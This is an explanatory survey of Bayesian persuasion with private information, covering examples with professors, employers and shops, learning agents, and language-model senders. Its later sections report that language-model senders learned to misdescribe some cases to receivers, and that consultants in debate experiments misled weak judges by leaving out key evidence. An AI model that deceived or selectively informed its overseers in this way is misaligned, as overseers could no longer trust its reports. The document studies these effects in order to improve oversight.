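Private knowledge can help a sender who has a limited choice of experiments. In one example, a defendant has a secret account in country A or country B, and the money is either legal or corrupt. All four combinations are equally likely. The prosecutor can investigate banks in only one country, and the judge convicts only if she is certain of guilt. A prosecutor who doesn't know where the account is gets a conviction 25 percent of the time. A prosecutor who does know always investigates the right country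 and gets a conviction 50 percent of the time. The judge also learns more, and she benefits if she values convicting the guilty, since all the extra convictions are correct.

In the paper's other main example, a shop sells phones of brands A, B and C. Customers fall into five equally common groups. One group should buy C. Two groups are suited to A and two to B, but only one group in each pair values its phone above the price, and the other should buy nothing. The customer doesn't know her own group. She buys C only if she is certain it is right for her. She buys A if she is sure she isn't suited to B and at least 80 percent sure she isn't someone who should buy nothing. The same rule applies to B, with the two brands swapped. The shop earns 12 on each sale of C and 10 on each sale of A or B.

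If the shop can run any product test, its best plan is to steer half of the C customers to A and half to B. Including these customers makes the recommendations for A and B more convincing, so the shop can also sell to 37.5 percent of the customers who should buy nothing, and it earns 7.5 per customer. Sales staff who can see which brand suits a customer would undo this plan, because they would rather prove to a C customer that C is right for her and earn 12. The shop's payoff then falls to 7.4, so it would do better to leave its staff untrained.

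The customer is better off with expert staff, since 90 of every 100 customers make the right choice instead of 65. Her buying rule implies that she is indifferent about the A and B phones she buys, so her gain comes from being directed to C. If the shop can test a customer's fit with only one of the brands A and B, expert staff raise the shop's payoff from 5 to 7.4 and the number of right choices from 50 to 90. Limiting what the staff know would hurt the customer in both cases, although it would help the shop in the first.

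### When a confident sender has to prove it

Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, finds that private knowledge can make the sender very informative. The sender's payoff rises with the receiver's belief that the state is good. If the receiver reads unexpected choices sensibly, either the sender's choice of scheme reveals what it knew, or the result of the scheme reveals the state. (Reading them sensibly means, roughly, attributing an unexpected choice to the kind of sender with the most to gain from it.)

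In an earlier version, *Bayesian signaling* (2014), Hedlund explains that a precise test is less risky for a sender with good private news. If optimistic and pessimistic senders were using the same imprecise test, an optimist could switch to one too precise for a pessimist to want to copy. The receiver would then recognise the optimist, so the two types would not keep using the same test.

An example with invented numbers shows how this hurts the optimist. The employer pays each candidate a salary equal to the probability that the candidate is strong, and the professor's payoff is the square root of that salary. The professor privately puts this probability at 45 percent for half of the candidates and 25 percent for the other half. If the employer knew the professor's opinion, the professor would offer no test, because the square root makes a certain salary better for the professor than a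 gamble with the same average.

If the employer doesn't know the professor's opinion, the professor can distinguish the better candidates from the others only by offering a test. By Hedlund's formulas, the professor offers the better candidates a test that four in five strong candidates pass and no weak candidate passes. A better candidate's salary is then 1 with probability 0.36 and about 0.14 otherwise. The professor's payoff is 0.60, compared with 0.67 if the employer knew the opinion. For a worse candidate, the same test would give the professor 0.50, no more than offering no test.

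The employer benefits because the professor has to prove the opinion. Her mean squared error in setting salaries is 0.132. It would be 0.218 if she knew the professor's opinion and 0.228 if the professor had none, so she would lose from either seeing the professor's early knowledge or limiting it. Hedlund calls this kind of gain an "ignorance rent" and notes that, as a result, the sender may want to disclose what it knows while the receiver refuses to listen.

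### When that informativeness fails

In *Constrained Persuasion with Private Information*, Kosenko (2023) shows that Hedlund's result depends on the sender being able to choose a test that fully reveals the state, and on the receiver being able to adjust her action by any amount, as with a salary. If either condition fails, optimistic and pessimistic senders may choose the same test and reveal much less.

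In the letter example, the employer makes a yes-or-no decision about hiring. Suppose the professor privately thinks that half of the candidates each have a 20 percent chance of being strong and the other half about 47 percent, so that one third are strong overall. The employer already hires everyone who gets praise, and a more precise test can't raise anyone's salary, so the professor has no reason to use a stricter test to show confidence in a candidate. The professor can therefore still use the coin-toss scheme for both groups. The formula for free tests in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) also allows any scheme, used for both groups, that praises every strong candidate and between a quarter and a half of the weak ones. The employer's payoff under these schemes is between 0 and 1/6, so she may gain from the professor's private opinion or gain nothing.

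In Jiang's main model, tests are costly for the sender, and good and bad results can have different costs. A drug company, for example, may have to pay for standard treatment when a patient doesn't recover, so bad results cost it more. Good results cost more for a start-up that pays its engineers a bonus for each working feature.

Unless good news is much costlier than bad, the sender's choice of test reveals what it knew, and every sender except the most pessimistic uses a more informative test than it would if its knowledge were public. If it is much costlier, precise tests become especially expensive for optimistic senders, who expect more good news. Optimists and pessimists may then choose the same test, and in some equilibria the receiver learns less than she would from a sender with no private knowledge.

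None of this changes the receiver's payoff in the cases Jiang compares. As in the letter example, the sender leaves her indifferent, so she gets what she would get with no evidence. More information benefits her only if she can commit to a higher standard of proof than she would otherwise apply, as a drug regulator may do by law. Jiang finds that, under such a standard, removing the sender's private knowledge or making it public hurts the receiver when bad news is costlier than good news. When good news is sufficiently costlier, either change can help her because it rules out the equilibria in which optimists and pessimists use the same uninformative test.

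## What happens when sender and receiver are reinforcement-learning agents?

The professors and employers in the earlier examples work out their best choices from known probabilities. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that starts without knowing those probabilities. It tries actions, collects numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after each observation. When two such agents play a persuasion game, the receiver has to learn what each message means from her rewards while the sender is still changing its signalling scheme.

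Lin and colleagues began this line of experiments. In one test, they varied how much of the state the receiver could see, and the sender received less reward when the receiver saw more. The one-shot theorem predicts this for a known observation, but it is about the sender's best scheme, which a learning agent may never find.

### The Markov signalling game

Lin and colleagues call their model a Markov signalling game. At each step, the sender sees the whole state *s* and the receiver sees only a part of it, *o*. The sender picks a message σ with probability φ(σ | *s*, *o*), and the receiver then picks an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *o*, σ). Both agents' rewards and the next state depend on the current state and the action, so the message affects them only through the receiver's action.

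The scheme φ can depend on *o*, so the sender knows what the receiver observes, and the sender's informational advantage is again *s* − *o*. Lin and colleagues describe variants in which the receiver sees something the sender does not, but leave them for future work.

The sender doesn't announce a scheme in this game. The receiver cares about her total reward over many steps, whereas most receivers in earlier sections make a single decision.

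### Why the agents end up ignoring messages

The standard way to train such an agent is policy gradient, which makes a choice more likely if high rewards tended to follow it. In the letter example, let *h*₁ be the probability that the employer hires after message 1, and *h*₀ the probability after message 0. Sending 1 instead of 0 changes the professor's expected payoff by *h*₁ − *h*₀, whether the candidate is strong or weak. So if she hires more often after 1, the professor learns to send 1 for every candidate. Hiring after message 1 then loses her 1/3 on average, and she learns to reject everyone. Once *h*₁ and *h*₀ are both 0, both messages earn the professor the same payoff, and learning stops.

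This is the cheap-talk outcome, in which both get 0, but the agents have reached it by trial and error. Lin and colleagues point out that this can also happen early in training, because the sender's first messages are nearly random and the receiver may learn to ignore them before they carry any information. After that, neither agent can restore communication alone.

### The signalling gradient

Lin and colleagues' first remedy changes how the sender learns. If η stands for the parameters of the signalling scheme, their signalling gradient is proportional to the average of

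*W*(*s*, *a*) · [∇ log φ(σ | *s*, *o*) + ∇ log π(*a* | *o*, σ)],

where *W*(*s*, *a*) is the sender's expected total reward after action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to η. The first term makes a message more likely if a profitable action followed it. The second passes through the receiver's policy and measures how a small change in the message would change her action. To compute it, the training program needs access to her policy and has to treat messages as if they could vary smoothly.

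Lin and colleagues say that plain policy gradient is biased because it leaves out the receiver's response, but this is doubtful. If the receiver's policy stays fixed during an update, plain policy gradient points in the right direction on average, because the rewards that follow each message already reflect her response. The second term estimates much the same quantity in another way, often with less noise, which may be why it helps. As Lin and colleagues use them, neither term accounts for how the receiver's policy will change as she learns, which they leave for future work.

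In the letter example, the second term also depends on the difference between *h*₁ and *h*₀, so the signalling gradient alone gives the professor the same incentive to overuse praise.

### An obedience penalty

The second remedy is a version of the obedience constraint adapted to learning. If messages are recommendations, a receiver can only follow or ignore them, and a few bad ones early in training may teach her to ignore them all. Lin and colleagues therefore allow messages of any kind, such as a picture of a map. Their extended obedience constraint requires

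Σ *d*(*s*) · φ(σ | *s*, *o*) · Σ [π(*a* | *o*, σ) − π(*a* | *o*, σ′)] · *W*ᴿ(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0

for every pair of messages σ and σ′. The first sum is over states and the second over actions, *d*(*s*) is how often state *s* occurs, and *W*ᴿ is the receiver's expected total reward. The constraint means that a receiver who gets σ does at least as well with her current response to σ as she would with her response to σ′. Lin and colleagues prove that the sender's optimum is the same as under the usual obedience constraints.

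In the letter example, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the professor sends message 1 about a strong and a weak candidate, respectively. The constraint for message 1 becomes (*h*₁ − *h*₀)(*p*/3 − 2*q*/3) ≥ 0. If the employer hires more often after message 1, this is the familiar condition *q* ≤ *p*/2, which can stop the professor from abusing her trust. But if she ignores the letters, *h*₁ = *h*₀ and the left-hand side is 0 whatever the professor writes, so the constraint can't rebuild her trust once it is lost.

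The training program subtracts a penalty from the sender's objective whenever the scheme violates a constraint. This penalty has much the same effect as commitment, because the programmer has limited the sender's choice of scheme in advance. Lin and colleagues nevertheless say that their approach lifts the commitment assumption, since the sender never announces a rule.

### The letter example with learning agents

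Lin and colleagues trained agents to play professors and employers with five methods, using at least 15 random starting points for each and counting the failed runs. In one method, DIAL, which comes from work on cooperating agents, the receiver passes information about her expected reward back to the sender, so the sender learns to tell her what she needs to know. The table gives the theoretical payoffs of the outcome each method approached.

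| Method | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Policy gradient with obedience penalty | 2/3 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient with obedience penalty | 2/3 | 0 |

In this task, the difference in results comes entirely from the penalty, not from the signalling gradient. Lin and colleagues expected the two gradients to perform alike, because one candidate's letter has no effect on the next candidate.

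They could also make the professor more honest by requiring the employer to gain at least ε from responding to the letters. They measured honesty as the difference between the probability of sending message 1 about a strong candidate and the probability of sending it about a weak one. This difference is 1/2 for the coin toss and 1 for honest letters. Honesty rose with ε and with the weight of the penalty, then levelled off.

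In some runs the professor learned to use 1 for strong candidates, in others 0, and the employer trained alongside always learned the right code. This casts doubt on Lin and colleagues' suggestion that a trained sender should be able to persuade any rational receiver. If an employer trained on one code read coin-toss letters from a professor who used the other, she would hire only the 100 weak candidates the professor had not praised, and would have to relearn what the messages meant.

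In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) later restored commitment by having the professor choose a scheme from a list, announce it, and keep it for 50 letters. The employer saw both the scheme and each letter. With no obedience penalty, the professor settled on praising every strong candidate and 45 percent of the weak ones, or on the same scheme with the two messages swapped. The 45 percent rate is just below the 50 percent at which the employer becomes indifferent. Over 100 trials of 200,000 letters each, the average payoffs were 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the employer. Together, the two experiments suggest that a learning sender needs something to hold it to its scheme, either a public announcement or a term in its training objective.

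### Two apples on a grid

Lin and colleagues' other task, Reaching Goals, takes place on a small grid with one red apple and one green one. The receiver moves one square at a time. The sender earns a reward when the receiver reaches the red apple, and the receiver earns one when she reaches the green apple. When she collects an apple, a new one of the same colour appears at random. At every step, each agent also receives a penalty that grows with the receiver's distance from that agent's apple. An episode lasts 50 steps.

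In the main experiments, the receiver sees only her own position, while the sender sees everything and sends her a picture of the grid. If the sender always showed her the red apple's location, the pictures would be of little use to her. If it always showed her the green apple's location, it would collect red apples only by luck. Two apples placed independently share a square about one time in nine on a 3 × 3 grid and one time in 25 on a 5 × 5 grid, so the players' interests conflict more often on the larger grid. The signalling gradient did matter in these experiments, and Lin and colleagues call it essential for communication over many steps.

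In an appendix, they compare three receivers on the 3 × 3 grid: one that sees nothing, one that sees her own position, and one that sees her position and the green apple. They report that the sender's payoff falls as the receiver sees more, and attribute this to the sender's shrinking informational advantage.

### What the three receivers can show

The evidence comes from learning curves for one small map and one algorithm, the signalling gradient with the obedience penalty. The conditions are favourable for the theorem, because the sender knows what the receiver sees and its gradient passes through the receiver's policy. The result suggests that this algorithm gets close enough to the best scheme for the predicted order to appear. It doesn't show what would happen if the receiver's observation were private.

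Letting the receiver observe more lowers the best payoff a sender could achieve, but it can raise the payoff of a sender that has failed to learn how to persuade. Suppose the professor and employer are trained by plain policy gradient instead, and the employer ends up ignoring the letters, as in the letter experiment. Giving the employer a test of accuracy 0.7 would then raise the professor's payoff from 0 to 0.43, just as it helps a professor who has no idea who is strong.

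The explanation in terms of *s* − *o* also needs a qualification. Even the receiver who sees most can't see the red apple, so the sender still knows something she doesn't. But the receiver earns nothing for red apples, and the red apple's location gives her no information about the green one, so by the definition used here the sender has no informational advantage left.

A one-shot simplification, not in the paper, shows why relevance matters more than the number of hidden facts. The receiver picks one of nine squares. She gets a payoff of 1 if it holds the green apple, and the sender gets 1 if it holds the red apple.

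- If she sees neither apple, the sender can always name the red apple's square. The green apple is as likely to be there as anywhere else, so under the usual tie-breaking rule she goes there, and the sender gets 1.
- If she sees only the red apple, every square is still equally likely to hold the green one, and the sender still gets 1.
- If she sees only the green apple, she goes straight to it. The sender gets 1 only when the apples share a square, for an average of 1/9.

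The sender loses almost all its influence if the receiver can see one of the apples, but none if she can see the other. Lin and colleagues did not test a receiver who sees her position and the red apple, a case that would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The sender has a little influence even over a receiver who sees the green apple, if she has several equally good routes to it. This may happen when the apple is diagonally across the grid. The sender could then point her to a route that passes the red apple. She does no worse by taking it, so the sender's payoff changes without her being harmfully manipulated.

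### A wider view on a larger grid

Sreenivas and Larson ran a similar comparison on a 10 × 10 grid with apples and diamonds. The receiver earns rewards only for apples. An angle describes how the sender's interests relate to the receiver's. At 0° the sender values the same things as the receiver, at 90° it values only diamonds, and at 180° it loses from every apple the receiver collects. The receiver sees either the squares next to it, about 10 percent of the grid, or those within five steps, about half of the grid.

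The sender's only choice is a probability *p*, which it announces at the start of each episode. At each step, it recommends the best move for the receiver with probability *p*, and otherwise the best move for itself. The receiver learns when to take the advice. If she rejects it, she heads for the nearest apple in view or, if she can't see one, moves at random. The table shows average rewards per episode after training, over ten trials.

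| Angle | Sender, narrow view | Sender, wide view | Receiver, narrow view | Receiver, wide view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 30° | 50.3 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| 45° | 49.5 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 49.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| 90° | 47.7 | −3.4 | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| 180° | −35.4 | −74.8 | −6.2 | 31.8 |

Unless their interests coincide, giving the receiver a wider view helps her and hurts the sender. At 60°, the receiver collects about 62 diamonds and 31 apples per episode with the narrow view, and about 8 diamonds and 65 apples with the wide one. The pattern held when Sreenivas and Larson gave her a better way to search for apples on her own.

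When the interests coincide (at 0°), the sender's payoff is the same with either view, but it gains less from giving advice when the receiver has the wide view. Without advice, the receiver earns −20.8 with the narrow view and 11.7 with the wide one. Since the sender and receiver get the same reward at 0°, the sender's gain from giving advice falls from 74.5 to 42.0.

The sender's losses at other angles are larger than Sreenivas and Larson's own theory implies. In their formula, the sender chooses the smallest *p* at which she does at least as well as she would alone:

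*p* = (*U* − *B*)/(*A* − *B*),

where *U* is her reward alone, *A* her reward if all the advice serves her, and *B* her reward if it all serves the sender. At 60°, their results suggest that *A* is about 53.7 and *B* about 11.0. With the wide view *U* is 11.7, so *p* should be only about 0.02. The sender had to choose *p* in steps of 0.2, but even at 0.2 it should have earned more than 40. It earned 18.

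A likely reason is that the formula has the receiver follow either all of the advice or none of it, while the receiver in the experiment decides at every step. She can go for an apple when she sees one and follow the advice when she doesn't. So a message has to be worth following given what she sees at that moment, which is how a known observation tightens the obedience constraints in the one-shot theorem. The sender could see the whole grid but had to fix *p* in advance, so it could not give different advice when an apple was in her view. Part of its loss may come from this restriction. The experiment compared only two views, so it can't show whether the payoff falls steadily between them.

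Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender take a share of the receiver's reward in exchange for advice. When the two agents' interests were fairly close, the sender gave good advice but took at least 80 percent of the reward when the receiver had the narrow view, and about 60 percent when it had the wide one. At 30°, the receiver kept 3.4 with the narrow view and 17.5 with the wide one. The wide view therefore protected the receiver from losing a larger share of its reward, as well as from bad advice.

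### Receivers who do not look ahead

Theory about persuasion over many steps helps separate what the receiver sees from how far ahead she plans. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Markov persuasion process, in which a sender with long-term goals faces a stream of receivers who each care only about the current step. One example is a ride-sharing platform, which knows where passengers are waiting but can't order its drivers to go there. Where a driver goes now affects which drivers are available later.

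The problem stays manageable when receivers are short-sighted, and Wu and colleagues solve it backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the sender solves a one-shot persuasion problem in which its payoff includes the value of the next state, while the receiver's obedience constraint involves only her immediate payoff.

The one-shot theorem then also holds for multiple steps. Suppose every receiver gets a more informative known observation about the current step. At the last step, the sender's best payoff can't rise. At the step before, the sender has fewer obedient schemes to choose from, and the states they lead to are worth no more to it than before, so its best payoff can't rise there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

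Wu and colleagues also give a learning method for a sender that starts without knowing the prior, its own payoffs or how states follow one another. The method assigns optimistic values to untried options so that the sender explores them, and it uses only schemes that receivers would still obey if the estimated prior were slightly wrong. The sender's total loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

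### Receivers who do look ahead

A receiver who plans ahead may reject an action that is best for her now, or accept one that is not. According to Wu and colleagues, Jiarui Gan and co-authors proved that computing even an approximately optimal policy against such a receiver is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, trace the hardness result to the restriction that the sender's advice can depend only on the current situation. They show that the sender can do strictly better if its advice also depends on what happened earlier. This history matters because the sender must compensate the receiver later if she passed up a good opportunity on its advice, but not if she had no such opportunity.

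Keeping track of every possible history would take too much memory, so Bernasconi and colleagues have the sender keep track of a promise instead. At each step, the sender recommends an action and promises the receiver a minimum expected reward from then on. If the sender always keeps its promises, the receiver can decide whether to obey just by comparing the current step's expected reward plus the promised reward with what she could get by disobeying. They show that such schemes are as good for the sender as any others, and give a reasonably fast method for finding one that the receiver has almost no reason to disobey.

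In the model, the sender permanently stops giving advice if the receiver disobeys once. This threat can make a far-sighted receiver easier to manipulate. When an employer has a private test that is 60% accurate and thinks only about the current candidate, the professor can praise only 67 of the 200 weak candidates.

Suppose the professor praises 90 weak candidates and will stop writing useful letters if the employer ever rejects someone he praised. Hiring a praised candidate who failed her test lowers the employer's payoff by about 0.15 on average. But the letters are worth 1/30 per candidate to her, and without them she would earn nothing, since the test alone is too weak to justify hiring anyone. She therefore hires praised candidates even when they fail, provided she expects at least five more candidates. The professor's payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.633, and the employer's falls from 0.111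 to 0.033. The more patient the employer is, the closer the professor can get to 2/3, and the less the privacy of her test protects her.

Giving the receiver a better observation that the sender also knows still can't raise the best payoff of a sender that can commit in this way, because the sender could give a less informed receiver the same information itself, even after she disobeyed. A receiver with a good observation also loses less if the advice stops.

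These results assume that the sender knows the probabilities. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, study a sender that has to learn them while advising a far-sighted receiver who sees only some of the random events. They prove that no learning method can, with high probability, give advice worth following in every round. At best, the receiver's average loss from following the advice shrinks towards zero. If the sender sees only the events that actually occur, reducing its own losses while learning may increase the receiver's.

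### Holding out for honesty

A patient receiver can make threats too. Lin and colleagues note that the employer could reject everyone, even when the letters satisfy the obedience constraints, to try to force the professor to be more honest later. The receivers in their experiments learned to maximise reward over a whole episode, but they treated the sender as part of the environment and could not plan for the sender's future learning. Lin and colleagues suggest giving the receiver that ability in future work.

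*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, argues that the sender in Bayesian persuasion has two separate advantages, knowing more and committing first. Even when the professor's knowledge stays the same, the payoffs depend on who commits first. If the professor does, the employer faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the professor gets 2/3 while the employer gets 0. If the employer can first commit to ignoring any dishonest letters, the professor does best to be honest, and both get 1/3.

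One test of the idea used language models to work out how rational players would behave. When the sender always proposed the scheme, its average payoff with OpenAI's o3 was 0.66, almost the maximum of 2/3. When the two sides took turns proposing, whoever made the final proposal averaged 0.49. Each kind of experiment had only 12 runs, and the main experiments varied who made the proposal without changing what the receiver could see.

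In the letter example, what the employer can observe affects how well she can hold out for honest letters. Without a test, she hires nobody if she ignores the letters, so the professor prefers honesty, which is worth 1/3, to getting nothing. With a known test of accuracy 0.8, an employer who ignores the letters still hires the 40 percent of candidates who pass. The professor then gets 0.40 from being ignored and only 1/3 from being honest, so the employer's threat to ignore the letters can't make them honest. The most she can demand is a scheme that leaves the professor with 0.40, such as praise for every strong candidate and 20 of the 200 weak ones. Her payoff is then 0.267, compared with 0.333 when she held out without a test.

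An employer with her own test could threaten to reject even the candidates who pass, which would still force the professor to be honest. But if she carried out the threat, she would lose 0.133 per candidate, the whole value of her test, whereas an employer without a test loses nothing by rejecting everyone. So when the receiver can hold out for honesty, seeing more for herself can weaken her position and raise the sender's payoff.

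## What happens when the sender is a language model and the receiver sees part of the evidence?

Language models can play the professor and the employer in ordinary English. The reinforcement-learning agents in the previous section had to learn from their rewards what each message meant, but a language model can already use and interpret praise. It also has tendencies from its earlier training, such as honesty, and may not apply Bayes' rule.

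Researchers have studied persuasion games played in text, debates before a judge who cannot read the source, and the training of AI systems by people who see only part of what the systems did. The main experiments don't vary what the receiver sees while holding the sender and task fixed, so they are only indirect evidence about the earlier theorems.

### Persuasion games in text

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used language models as the professor and employer in the letter example. The state is a written description of the student's background, and the message is a whole letter. The payoffs are the same as before. The employer reads the letter but not the description.

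A signalling scheme that gave the probability of every possible letter would be unmanageable, so Li and colleagues have the sender choose a prompt instead, the written instructions that a language model follows. A prompt might ask for a positive tone or for little detail about the student's background. Each side starts with one instruction. A program plays sample games to estimate the payoffs for every pair of instructions, and a solver finds an equilibrium in which each side may mix several of them. A language model then proposes a new instruction for each side that should do better against the other side's mix. The program adds these to the list and repeats the process until neither side has a new instruction to add.

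To reproduce commitment, Li and colleagues include in the employer's prompt the parts of the professor's prompt that shape the letters. They also penalise the professor for breaking an estimated obedience constraint, as Lin and colleagues did with their learning agents.

The second game is Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, except that the prosecutor selects from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. In the third game, the police decide what to announce about their patrols. Suppose 20 officers each patrol a different mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is twice what a driver gains from it. The driver obeys the limit wherever she thinks there is at least a 50% chance of a patrol. If the police say nothing, she speeds everywhere. If they announce the exact locations, she obeys on 20 miles. They do best by naming 40 miles that include all the patrols, because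 she then obeys on all 40.

Li and colleagues first restricted each message to a clear signal, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend". They report that the models reproduced the known equilibria, which in the letter game give the professor a payoff of 2/3 and the employer 0. The match was approximate, since after about ten rounds players could still gain roughly 0.1 by switching to their best responses. Results with free-form text were only slightly worse. In both versions, the sender learned to describe strong students, guilty defendants and patrolled roads accurately, and to misdescribe some of the others.

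Removing the obedience penalty changed how often the sender lied, but removing the copied instructions made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender who meets many receivers needs a reputation for credibility, which can replace commitment. But each of these games ends after one message, so any reputation would have to form during the repeated rounds of training.

The models' earlier training also affected the results. Li and colleagues found that models with safety training were poor at hiding information, so they added a second model to score how well each message obscured the truth. When they used a model without safety training, the sender sometimes described the good cases inaccurately, even though accuracy there is in its own interest. A language model may therefore fall short of the sender's best payoff for reasons unrelated to what the receiver knows.

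In a five-step version, the same receiver remembered earlier messages. The sender began fairly honestly, then lied more, then lied less as the receiver started to retaliate. It ended with a low rate of lying. The receiver's retaliation resembles the strategy of the employer in the previous section who holds out for honest letters.

The receiver has no evidence of her own in any of these games. Li and colleagues came closest to changing her information in a test where they fixed the sender's messages to be either uninformative or completely honest. She learned the best response to both in all three games.

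Putting the rule in the receiver's prompt requires someone who controls both prompts. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader instead explains its own information structure during the conversation, without committing to it beforehand. For example, a professor might write that he praises all strong students and half of the weak ones. In the theory, this announcement is cheap talk unless something holds him to it. A receiver who believes it anyway trusts the sender more than the sender's incentives justify.

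Language models also differ in how well they reason about such games. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin and colleagues first tested five models on 62 settings with known theoretical solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched the theory closely enough to be used in the main experiments. Evidence from those two models therefore can't show how a typical language model would behave as a receiver.

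### Receivers who move too far

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested senders on 475 contested claims from debate websites and similar collections, varying which models played sender and receiver. The receiver states her position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the sender's payoff is that number. She sees only the claim and the sender's messages, but she can also draw on what she learned in training.

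With Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 raised the average score by 0.23 with a single message and by 1.27 over three rounds of conversation. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62, respectively. Reinforcement learning increased a much smaller Llama sender's gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38.

The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender in the single-message test. DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved the Llama receiver. Even the small Llama sender, before training in persuasion, moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points. Most of that movement therefore seems to come from Mistral-7B's tendency to agree with arguments.

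DeepSeek-R1 raised each of the three receivers' average scores by more than one point on the seven-point scale over three rounds. A rough calculation shows that no sender could do this to a Bayesian receiver who shares the sender's prior and reports her average estimate rounded to the nearest whole number. Her estimates after the possible messages must average to her estimate beforehand, so only rounding can change her average score. Rounding can lower the first score by at most half a point and raise the later ones by at most half a point, which limits the total increase to one point.

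A receiver could move further if she chose her position in some other way, or if she started out more sceptical than the sender's information justified, though in the second case the two would not share a prior. Cheng and You acknowledge that their receivers are not perfectly Bayesian, but the 45 people they asked to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama receiver mostly found the changes in position reasonable in direction and size. However, changes that look reasonable in each conversation can still be too favourable to the sender on average.

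### Judges who cannot read the story

A second line of research studies how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In consultancy, the experimenters assign one model an answer to argue for, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge may question the model. Consultancy is close to a persuasion game with one sender, though the sender commits to nothing and learns which answer to defend before it speaks.

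In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. Only the advisers could read the stories. The most persuasive advisers were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that generated 16 arguments and used the one that another model rated most convincing. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

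| Judge | No story, no adviser | No story, consultancy | No story, debate | Full story, no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The last figure for humans is an estimate that Khan and colleagues base on earlier readers of the same collection of stories.

Debate closed about three fifths of the gap between a language-model judge with no help and one that could read the story. The comparison with the last column shows how much the missing text helps the judge, but the judge also loses the advisers when it gains the story. These figures therefore don't measure how much less a consultant could mislead a judge that had read some of the story, which is the effect the theory is about.

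The advisers could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Unlike Min and Ederer's lie detector, the program checks only the quotations, not whether the answer is true. Khan and colleagues think their results hold only where advisers can offer verified evidence. Otherwise an adviser with the wrong answer could invent a different story that supports it, and the judge couldn't tell.

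A consultant who quotes accurately can still mislead the judge by leaving out the passages that matter. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues reviewed human judges' mistakes and found that in 52 percent of those made in consultancy, the consultant was dishonest and the judge could not get the key evidence from them. In a debate, the opponent can also read the story and has a reason to quote the missing passage. Debates failed in other ways, and in a quarter of those that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after only one round.

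In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive advisers made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Half of the answers assigned to consultants are wrong, so a judge who was always persuaded would be right half of the time. In debate, extra skill helped the adviser arguing for the right answer more than the one arguing for the wrong answer. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy, even though it let them steer the advisers towards what they were unsure of.

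### When the adviser chooses its answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including science questions, mathematics and problems with images. In some tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge could not read. In the others, their only advantage was that they were usually more capable than the judge. Apart from the advisers' arguments, the judge saw only the question and two possible answers in both kinds of task, so the experiment varied the informational advantage by changing what information the advisers had.

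Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the advisers had an article, debate also beat a judge who answered alone without the article, but it did not beat a judge who could read it. When there was no article, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. An adviser with no extra facts can still point out a step in the reasoning that the judge missed, which a fully rational receiver would not need, but in these tests that help was usually small.

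Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges were just as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the consultant chooses the right answer to 90 of 100 questions and the judge agrees with it 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The judge is then right on 72 of those 90 questions and 2 of the other 10, or 74 in total. If the experimenters had assigned the answers by coin toss, the same judge would be right about half the time. Assigning the answers therefore makes a single adviser look worse than it might be in practice.

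If the judge's decisions are used as rewards to train the adviser, her errors still matter because she approves 8 of its 10 wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues found that when the adviser faced an opponent, judges followed it slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. If those rates fell to 75 and 40 percent in the example, the judge's accuracy would stay about the same, at 73.5 questions right, but she would approve only 4 wrong answers instead of 8.

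*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats a consultant that chooses its own answer as the fairer comparison, because a consultant assigned an answer may have to defend one it would not endorse. The paper looks at areas where answers can be verified and concludes that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models. Most users of language models never hear from an opponent, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

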